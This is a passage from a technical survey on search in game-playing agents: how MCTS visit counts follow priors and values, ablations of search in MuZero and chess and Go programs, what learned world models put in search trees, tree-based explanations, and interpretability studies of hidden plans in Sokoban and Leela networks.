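Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program runs 100 simulations with *c* = 1.5, the constant in Braun's chess program (*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, 2026). Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and unvisited moves count as 0. For simplicity, every visit to a move returns the same value, although in a real search the values shift as the tree grows.

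| Move | Prior | Visits if all values are 0 | Value in the second case | Visits in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.1 | 19 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.5 | 79 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

When all the values are equal, only the second term of the score matters, and the visits reproduce the prior. The program plays A, as the network would without a search. In the second case it plays B. The position and the network are the same in both cases, but deleting the tree would change the move only in the second.

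A shortcut gives nearly the same counts. A visit lowers the score of the move that receives it, and the program always takes the highest score, so the three scores tend to draw level at some common value *u*. Setting each score equal to *u* and rearranging gives

1 + *N*(*a*) = *c* · √100 · *P*(*a*) / (*u* − *Q*(*a*)) = 15 · *P*(*a*) / (*u* − *Q*(*a*)).

The three left-hand sides must add up to 103. With equal values, this gives 60.8, 29.9 and 9.3 visits. With values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0, *u* is about 0.556 and the visits are 18.7, 79.6 and 1.7. The shortcut allows fractions of a visit, so its results differ from the true counts by up to one visit.

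The same formula shows how strong the evidence must be to overturn the prior. If A and C have equal values, B overtakes A once its value is about 0.09 higher. With 10,000 simulations, a lead of 0.01 is enough. Grill and colleagues showed that, in general, the visit shares approximate the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior, and that the penalty's weight shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. A short search therefore mostly follows the prior, but a long one can override it on slight evidence.

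The prior also determines which moves the tree covers. In the second case, the search first visits C on the twenty-first simulation. This would be true even if C won the game immediately, because the program has no information about C's value until it tries the move. If the search stopped after 20 simulations, the displayed tree would not include C or show that a move was missing.

A misleading prior can badly hurt an agent's performance. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) trained agents in one maze and tested them in altered ones, including some where the old best route was now wrong. Dropping the prior from the search helped the standard agent in some of these mazes, but it still did far worse than a modified planner. The modified planner's performance fell almost to zero when the researchers let its search loop.

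### What search contributed to MuZero

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues ran an ablation study of MuZero, removing parts of the system to find out what each contributed. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies (a running cheetah, a standing humanoid and the double pendulum Acrobot).

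MuZero uses search to produce the targets that the policy network learns to predict, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions when the trained agent is tested. Hamrick and colleagues built five variants that used search for some or all of these purposes.

| Variant | Full search sets the targets | Search acts during training | Search acts at test time | Median score |
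|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

An untrained policy scores 0% on this scale. The variants that didn't use full search for their training targets still looked one step ahead with the model, so they all had a little planning in training. Using search in training raised the median by 43.6 points, and using it at test time added the last 9.7. In a separate comparison that left out Go, Hamrick and colleagues ran trained agents with and without search and found that search added 7.4 points.

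The loss was much larger than the median on Acrobot and Go, and zero in Hero. Without search at test time, agents that had trained with it kept only 32.6% of full performance on Acrobot and 55.5% on Go. In Go, they beat Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, in 40% of games, compared with 72% for the full agent.

Larger trees did not always lead to better choices, and sometimes led to worse ones. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations, far above what most of the agents had used in training, the median fell 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's score. They suspect that errors in the learned model build up over longer imagined sequences. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, had found a similar difference between domains. In Go the agent kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer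 than those in its training, while in Atari games it improved only up to about 100 simulations.

None of the five variants trained without search and then used it at test time. The 9.7 points therefore measure what search adds to a network that has already learned from search. A network without that training might gain much more, because search would have more errors in its prior to correct.

### Later ablations

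Later studies also found that search matters a great deal in training. *PriorZero* (2026) describes an agent for text adventure games in which a language model supplies the prior at the root and MCTS searches a learned world model. Without MCTS, the agent did only moderately well in one game, *detective*, and collapsed in a harder one, *zork1*. The paper attributes this to the loss of the better training targets that search produces. The collapse is therefore only weak evidence of how often the tree changes a fully trained agent's action.

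*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) isolates the effect of search at decision time more cleanly. Several agents played 9×9 Go and chess using the same networks, differing only in the rule that guided their search. One rule beat all the others at every search budget. Because the networks were identical, the difference must come from the search during play. However, all the agents shared one set of tuning parameters, which may have suited some rules better than others.

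### Removing a rule from the search

The usual ablation compares a complete agent with one that never had the component being tested. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that this comparison can't separate the component's effect on training from its effect during play. The results below come from their 2026 revision.

They trained AlphaZero-style agents on 9×9 Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and on full-size Go. Some agents had a tactical rule at the root of their search that picked out urgent moves, such as blocking a row of four or rescuing stones that the opponent was about to capture. The soft form of the rule raised the priors of these moves, and the forcing form restricted the search to them whenever any existed. The network never received the rule's output, so it could learn from the rule only through the visit counts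 and the resulting games.

Li and colleagues switched the rule on or off separately in training and in testing. Every agent ran 32 simulations per move in every test, so only the rule varied. The score is the share of positions requiring an immediate defence where the agent found a correct one.

| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| none | forcing | 100% | 99.4% |
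| soft | off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| forcing | off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| forcing | forcing | 100% | 99.6% |

Training with the forcing rule had a lasting effect of 12.6 points in Gomoku and 33.2 in Go, measured with the rule off. Training with the soft rule had about as large an effect, so the effect did not depend on deleting the alternatives. But agents trained with the forcing rule still did far better with it on than off. Li and colleagues call this difference the dependence gap, and it was 73.7 points in Gomoku and 65.8 in Go.

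An ordinary ablation would report only the first and last rows. In Gomoku they are 86.2 points apart, and that difference is the sum of two others:

(last row − first row) = (trained with the rule, rule off − first row) + (last row − trained with the rule, rule off)

The first bracket on the right is what the network learned, and the second is the dependence gap. Separating them requires testing the trained agent with the rule off. Measuring the rule's effect during play on an agent that never trained with it, and subtracting that from the total, would understate what the network learned, because the rule has less to add once the network has learned part of the behaviour. In Gomoku this effect is also 86.2 points, so the subtraction would wrongly suggest that the network had learned nothing.

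The size of the dependence gap needs careful interpretation. The forcing rule allows only correct moves whenever it detects an emergency, which guarantees a score near 100%. The agents were also weak players. The Go networks had trained on only about 1,300 games each, and a stronger agent might have learned more of the rule.

Li and colleagues kept the search running, although they describe their question as "what is left when the search teacher walks away". This matters most in Gomoku, where the network's own probability for correct tactical moves rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, while those moves' share of the search's visits doubled from 5% to 10%. Much of the improvement came from 32 simulations amplifying a small change in the prior. In Go, the network's own probability rose from 0.3% to 24%, and the share of visits was almost the same. Part of what counts as "learned" in Gomoku may therefore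 need a search tree before it changes a move.

What the networks learned also transferred poorly. In one Gomoku training run, Li and colleagues tested the agents on new examples of familiar patterns. The agent trained with the forcing rule defended correctly in 47 of 271 positions, and the one trained without it in none, a difference of 17.3 percentage points. On arrangements of stones unlike any in training, they scored 67 and 48 out of 1,500, a difference of 1.3 points. With the forcing rule switched on, every agent solved 1,461 of those 1,500 positions, so testing only the complete agent would have hidden the networks' poor transfer.

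When Li and colleagues switched on the soft rule for these unfamiliar positions, it worked as well as the forcing rule at the start of training, but by the end the agents solved only 55% to 61% of the positions with it. The rule adds a limited bonus to the prior, and as training sharpened the network's own preferences, they increasingly outweighed the bonus.

### Playing strength with and without search

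The longest-running evidence on the role of search at decision time comes from measurements of playing strength, which researchers usually express in Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) reports that in DeepMind's 2017 experiments, the same AlphaGo Zero network was rated about 2,000 points higher with search than without it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays like a weak professional without search, like one of the world's top 500 players with 8 simulations per move, and at a superhuman level beyond 128. Braun's chess program, trained in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, gained almost 1,600 rating points from search.

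| Date | Program | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | – | – | about 2,000 |
| 2022 | KataGo | about 2,738 | about 4,500 with 512 simulations | about 1,762 |
| 2026 | Braun's chess program | 1,658 | 3,251 with 100,000 simulations | 1,593 |

Only the gains within a row mean much, because each study measured its ratings against different opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) mentions one chess network without search that was rated 2895 against people online and 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. Ratings for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, are also hard to compare. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which found signs that one of Leela's networks considers future moves internally, cites online ratings above 2600 for a bot that used a Leela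 network without search. Miłosz and colleagues use a figure of 2374, on another scale, for a newer and stronger network. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions of Leela that combined this type of network with search finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine.

"Without search" can also refer to different baselines. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela in three ways: playing the move with the highest prior, using the value network to rate the position after each legal move and playing the highest-rated move, and running 400 simulations. The second method looks one move ahead and usually plays better than the prior alone, so using it as the baseline makes the tree's measured contribution smaller. The effect of removing a reasoning trace similarly depends on what replaces it.

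Most of the gain in strength comes from the first simulations. Braun's program rose by about 800 points with its first 100 simulations per move, and by only 137 when the number went from 10,000 to 100,000. The gain also depends on whether each simulation can use the results of earlier ones. When Braun had the program explore sixteen branches at once, choosing each without the results of the others, its estimated strength at 100 simulations fell by about 235 points, even though the network and the number of simulations were the same.

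More search could not fully make up for a weaker network. A version of Braun's network with about a thirteenth of the parameters needed 100,000 simulations to play roughly as well as the original did with 1,000. Training a network to do without search is also hard. Miłosz and colleagues retrained the Leela network on games it played against itself with no tree, and their best version gained about 17 points. The training run was short, so it doesn't show how far the approach could go.

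These ratings don't measure how often the tree changes a move. A program could gain hundreds of rating points if the search corrected a few blunders per game and confirmed the network's first choice everywhere else. Braun reports that a search of 600 simulations chose the same move as one of 10,000 in 72.4% of positions, so the extra simulations changed the move in more than a quarter of them, even though both searches started from the same priors. The extra simulations made the most difference where a few moves were in close competition, and the least where the result was already clear or the visits were spread thinly over many moves.

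As networks improve, search corrects them less on average. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) compared the priors of an early and a late KataGo network with the results of 100,000-simulation searches. The later, stronger network was closer to its search results on average, but its largest disagreements were more extreme than the weaker network's. A low average can therefore hide the positions where the tree matters most, and finding them requires comparing the prior with the visit counts move by move.

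## What the positions inside a search tree represent

A person has to read the search tree to learn why a search changed the move, but even a tree that decides the move can mislead its reader. Every node in AlphaZero's tree is a position that could occur under the rules of the game. In MuZero's tree, each node is an array of numbers called a hidden state, which need not match any board position.

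### Value equivalence

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a screen image, into the initial hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. Training runs the model five steps along a recorded game and penalises errors in the predicted rewards, policies and values. The model is never trained to reproduce the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes the hidden state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

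A formal account of this idea, called value equivalence, comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let *v* be any function that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the Bellman update of *v* at state *s* is

T_π *v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ *v*(*s′*) ],

where π supplies the action *a*, the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and γ discounts later rewards. This is the number a planner gets by looking one step ahead and applying *v* to whatever it finds. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set.

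Suppose an action leads to position X or position Y with equal chance, and *v* is 0.8 at X and 0.2 at Y, so its average is 0.5. A model that always predicts a third position Z, with *v*(Z) = 0.5, gives the same update, even though Z can never follow that action. The model is no longer equivalent to the true one if we add a second function that is 1 at X and 0 at both Y and Z, because that function's true average is 0.5 and the model gives 0. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the true one remains. A planner needs far fewer functions than that, so a model can support correct planning even when the positions it predicts do not exist.

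The example is close to how MuZero handles chance. Its deterministic model predicts exactly one next state for each action. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that such a model can still give correct one-step values in a random environment. But when a model that draws the next state at random is trained with MuZero's loss, its predictions can vary too little. In the simplest case, the loss is the squared error of the average predicted value plus the variance of the predictions, so training favours futures that vary less than the real ones. A reader of the model's rollouts would then see too little uncertainty. The researchers correct for this by estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss.

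*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) applies the same principle to newer agents, whose hidden state can be good enough for control even if people cannot interpret it.

### Searching without the prior

MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, but the trained model may fall short of it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with agents trained on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. The experiments compared the total reward the model predicted for many sequences of actions with the total reward the environment gave. The error was near zero for short sequences and grew with length, even on the agent's own preferred actions. It was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

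They then searched with either the learned model or the true environment, and with either the network's prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts to isolate the model's contribution. With the uniform prior, the learned model supported some competent play in Cart Pole, though far less than the true environment did, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the network's prior, search improved somewhat on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

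He and colleagues infer that the prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, simulated trajectories had smaller value errors under the network's prior than under the uniform one, which supports this. However, removing the value network makes the test harsher than normal play. The complete agents did much better with search than without it in all three tasks. None of the tasks was a board game, where MuZero's model seems to work best.

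The problem remains even with an accurate model. Hamrick and colleagues took trained MuZero agents and replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper. Play collapsed, even when they used the real simulator so that every node was a genuine state. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the one with the highest value. Agents that did this played substantially worse than agents that followed the prior.

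With the simulator in place, the value function was the only learned component still in use. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that it is unreliable for positions that follow low-prior actions, which the agent had rarely visited in training. Choosing the highest of several unreliable values increases the error, because it favours the action whose value is most overestimated. Scanning a tree for promising moves that the agent "missed" favours overestimated moves in much the same way.

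### Decoding a MuZero tree

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what the nodes contain by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screen images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry by the twentieth. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong.

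MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the root of its search tree, and it does not stop a branch when the game ends. The tree can therefore contain positions that could not occur in a real game. In one decoded Gomoku tree, a player puts a stone on an occupied point, and in another branch White completes five in a row after Black has already won. The share of nodes beyond the end of the game grew as the real game neared its finish and as the number of simulations increased.

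The value still favoured Black after White's impossible row. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. MuZero's training encourages this by treating a finished game as a state that repeats forever, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. The branch is useless as a forecast of moves, but its estimate of who wins is still usable.

Averaging also helps, since the search uses the mean of many estimates. If each estimate is *v* = μ + δ, where μ is the correct value and δ the error, that mean is μ plus the mean error. In Go, individual estimates got worse with depth, but averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging did little to reduce them, though they remained bounded. Guei and colleagues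 measured this along games that were actually played, so their results are weaker evidence about unlikely branches, where He and colleagues had found the largest errors. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the searches used thousands of simulations.

An ordinary MuZero agent has no decoder. Training one alongside the model encourages the hidden states to retain more of the picture, so an ordinary agent's hidden states may hold less information about the board. Adding the decoder changed playing strength little, so the findings about play probably apply to ordinary agents too. A blurry decoded image also doesn't show which component failed, because the encoder, the model of what follows from each action and the decoder can each fail separately (*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*,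 2026). A misplaced stone, for example, may come from the decoder misreading a hidden state that worked well for the search.

### Realistic futures that are wrong

A blurry board is a visible sign of error, but more recent work has found failures without one. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested released world models that predict the visual features of future camera images. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal image, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It does not build a tree.

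On the Wall navigation task, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of search but only 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from at least one round had solved. The longer search had found action sequences that scored well because of the model's errors. In all but one of these failures, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The predicted distance to the goal distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance.

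This did not happen in every case. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Their repair uses a small network to estimate the actions that would connect consecutive predicted states, then penalises plans whose actions do not match. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. The mismatch between the planned actions and the predicted future was therefore informative, though a person looking only at the predicted images would not see it.

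Language models can also serve as world models. In a small simulated task from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), an agent that looked two steps ahead using a language model's predicted states scored 0, compared with 5.0 for a simple rule with no lookahead and an average of 3.8 for random actions. Looking three steps ahead with a world model written as code scored 7.5, as high as looking ahead with the real environment. Some of the language model's failures may have been formatting errors, because the software treated any reply it could not parse as a prediction that nothing would change.

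In all these cases, the imagined future helps cause the action even though it is false. It accurately records what the planner relied on but misleads the reader about what will happen.

### Explanations built from the tree

Most explanations of a search draw on the visit counts, the value estimates and the most-visited line, which follows the most-visited action from each node. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) used templates to turn such statistics into sentences, for agents that play many different games using the real rules. According to the text generated for a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent chose the move with more visits, although another move had an estimated win probability 0.02% higher.

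That is a correct account of what decided the move, and it depends on knowing the program's exact rule. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, for example, that Leela's search can include a small bonus for shorter wins. An explanation that mentioned only values and priors would omit this bonus.

The same statistics are easy to overinterpret. In one of Kowalski and colleagues' Gomoku examples, the chosen move had an estimated win probability of 54.9%, and 95 other moves had higher estimates. The generated text describes the position as balanced but lists 89 moves as a "highly likely win". The agent had run 4,671 simulations over 221 moves, so many of those estimates probably come from only a few simulated games. The text attributes the choice to a different statistic, the AMAF score, which averages the results of simulations in which a move appeared at any stage, not only as the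 first move.

A search tree can prove a result when the program has the exact rules and has followed every relevant line to the end of the game. One explanation from Kowalski and colleagues describes a forced win in two turns, which is a fact about the game regardless of any network's estimate. MuZero's tree can't provide such a proof, because its model may allow illegal moves and continue past the end of the game.

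Recent systems let people ask questions in ordinary language. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025) translates a question into logical expressions and evaluates them on the tree. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that needs no hand-written logic. It records the tree, and a language model identifies the state and action the question concerns and writes an answer from the stored statistics. If the tree has too little evidence, the system runs more simulations from the relevant node before answering.

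Lu and colleagues tried it on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Fifteen answers passed every check, but the checks only covered whether an answer mentioned the key evidence, so an answer could pass with wrong numbers. In the published example, the user asks why the agent moved left. The explanation gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next, and leaves out one of the four moves. It attributes the choice to the highest average value but gives no visit counts for the alternatives, so the reader can't check whether a different move had more visits.

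The extra simulations may show what the search would have found on a neglected branch, but they ran after the agent had chosen, so any answer based on them is post hoc. A careful system would mark which statistics existed when the agent acted.

### Why the network valued a position

In the earlier example of a search over moves A, B and C, the tree can show that the search chose B because its value was 0.5 and A's was 0.1, and which deeper positions produced those averages. But even a flawless explanation of this sort doesn't show why the network gave each of those positions the value it did.

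Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, try to find chess reasons for Stockfish's moves from outside the engine. They use Stockfish to play out continuations of its preferred move and of a weaker one. They then look for motifs, yes-or-no properties such as having a passed pawn, that hold in the first set of positions but not in the second. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on three groups of unseen positions: good continuations, continuations of the weaker move, and positions that resemble the good ones but where a later mistake has lost the advantage. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but also held in the third, so it scored low.

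When Press and Golubev asked Claude Fable 5 directly for motifs, the average score was 3.1%. It rose to 29.6% when the model first built a library of motifs by testing its proposals on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the library method in about 60% of comparisons, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%.

Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A player can learn something true about the position from a motif even if Stockfish's network reached its evaluation in a different way.

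## Planning inside the network that is never displayed

Unlike Press and Golubev, some researchers look inside the network, and they sometimes find a plan in its activations that no tree, rollout or written trace displays. An agent that shows no planning may therefore still have planned. This also limits what the search ablations can establish, because switching off MuZero's tree leaves in place any lookahead the policy network does by itself.

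Researchers can just as easily conclude too much from a hidden plan, because a network can work out a good move partway through its computation and then play a different one.

### A Sokoban agent with no world model

Model-free agents learn which actions lead to reward without learning a separate model of what each action does. One such design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), rivals MuZero at Sokoban. It also solves more levels when given extra time before its first move, which suggests planning, though a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have the same effect. The network's memory has three layers, each a grid laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square. Before every move, the network updates all three layers three times, in steps called ticks.

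Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed what a plan in this memory might look like and then searched for it. They defined two concepts for every square of the board:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game and, if so, from which side it will next do so.
- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, which way the next one will go.

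Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The true value depends on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so a probe that reads it from the activations is reading a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. Probes given only the 32 activations at one square did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

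The probes' readings, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which Bush and colleagues liken to a parallel search from both ends. In some examples, a longer route replaces one that turns out to be blocked, or two boxes swap targets. The researchers' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from looking at such examples, so it is weaker than their evidence that the plans exist.

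The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, its plan came closer to what it went on to do. The researchers also compared versions of the agent saved during training. The better the probes could read a plan from a version, the more extra levels that version solved when it stood still for five steps first.

To find out whether the plan affected behaviour, they edited it. If *g* is the set of numbers at a square and *w*ₖ is the direction that the probe associates with value *k*, the edit is

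*g′* = *g* + *w*ₖ.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one for either the agent or a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
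|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some runs and hardly at all in others, but edits along the probes' directions worked better in every layer. The hidden plan therefore influences the agent's moves.

### How the Sokoban plan forms and competes

The levels in those interventions were hand-made and simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels with their own DRC agent. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations through this probe redirected the agent as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked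 without getting the box stuck.

The probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but edits made with it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. Once the researchers stopped imposing a poor box plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

At the start of a level, the agent often walks in circles. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the circling seems to give the network more time to compute before it makes a move it can't undo.

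Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent was not searching. They could not find several plans held at once, or any value attached to a plan. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would have to examine.

A year later, the same group found that they could read the plan without a probe (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. Many channels each represent future movement in a single direction. Wiping what 59 of these path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to 37 path channels picked at random by 41.3%.

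Editing the channels for the agent's movements redirected it 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the old probe, which had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The new edits failed in the remaining cases because these channels matter only while the agent is not pushing a box. The levels that Bush and colleagues built for the agent's own route depend on a walk without box-pushing, which may be why their edits worked so well.

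The network's weights also show how it builds the plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, the network represented both at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the two paths left both active.

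This is a way of choosing between plans, which the earlier study had not found, but it does not seem to rely on predicted reward. The agent loses a little reward with each step in training, yet the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route reaches the box first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The finished plan alone would show the preferred route but not how the network chose it.

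### Looking ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network is much larger than the Sokoban agent's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examined it with the engine's search switched off. The network processes the board's 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, so an experimenter can look for information about a move on the squares involved in that move.

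The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

They tested this by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. They changed a detail of each position so that the winning move no longer worked, ran the network on the altered position, and copied its activations into the original run one square at a time. In the middle layers, patching the square where White's *next* move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by 0.55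 on average.

One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the later move's landing square to the immediate move's landing square. Deleting this link, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In most of their puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first piece has just landed, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They also could not explain why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered less. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this varies a lot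 between positions.

### Winning moves that the last layer discards

The original look-ahead study used only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles where the network finds the right move and then discards it.

The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that feeds the activations after a given layer directly into the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. They had to adapt it for Leela because the network rescales its activations after each step, and the output stage normally receives activations that have passed through every rescaling. They kept the later layers' rescalings but set everything else those layers would have added to zero. This gave them a full set of move probabilities at every layer.

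The researchers had these readouts play each other to check that they meant something. The readout taken before the first layer was rated 351 Elo, the one just before the last layer 1,670, and the complete network 2,268. In one puzzle, the favoured move changed through the layers from simple queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice.

In many other puzzles, the right move ranked first in some middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using the same filters as the earlier study. They also required the complete network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones, so it could continue the solution once given the first move. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate. Most of the right moves were checks or captures,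 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose.

The middle layers favour checks and captures, which are often right in puzzles, so they may have picked the correct move without solving these puzzles. To test this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests. Patching the landing square of the later move again had an unusually large effect. The same attention link also mattered, and in 61.6% of the puzzles it had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 links combined. Probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

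So the network did look ahead, though that may not have been the only reason it ranked the right move first. The researchers took puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, other links or simpler pattern recognition were enough to keep it there.

To find out what displaced the right moves, the researchers measured which features of a position each layer favours. For a feature *c*, such as the safety of one's own king, the preference of layer ℓ is

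Δ*c*_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(*m*) · [*c*(position after *m*) − *c*(position now)],

where π_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move *m*. This is how much the feature would improve on average if the layer chose the move. The scores for each feature came from the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and late layers put increasing weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

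The researchers then steered the activations just before the last layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's output. They calculated the steering direction from ordinary play, not puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the forgetting. It is less clear that the steering only uncovered a solution that was already there. In the general set, the steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and it made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so any push towards aggression will help on many of them. The last layer also helps far more than it harms overall, accounting for almost 600 points of the network's playing strength.

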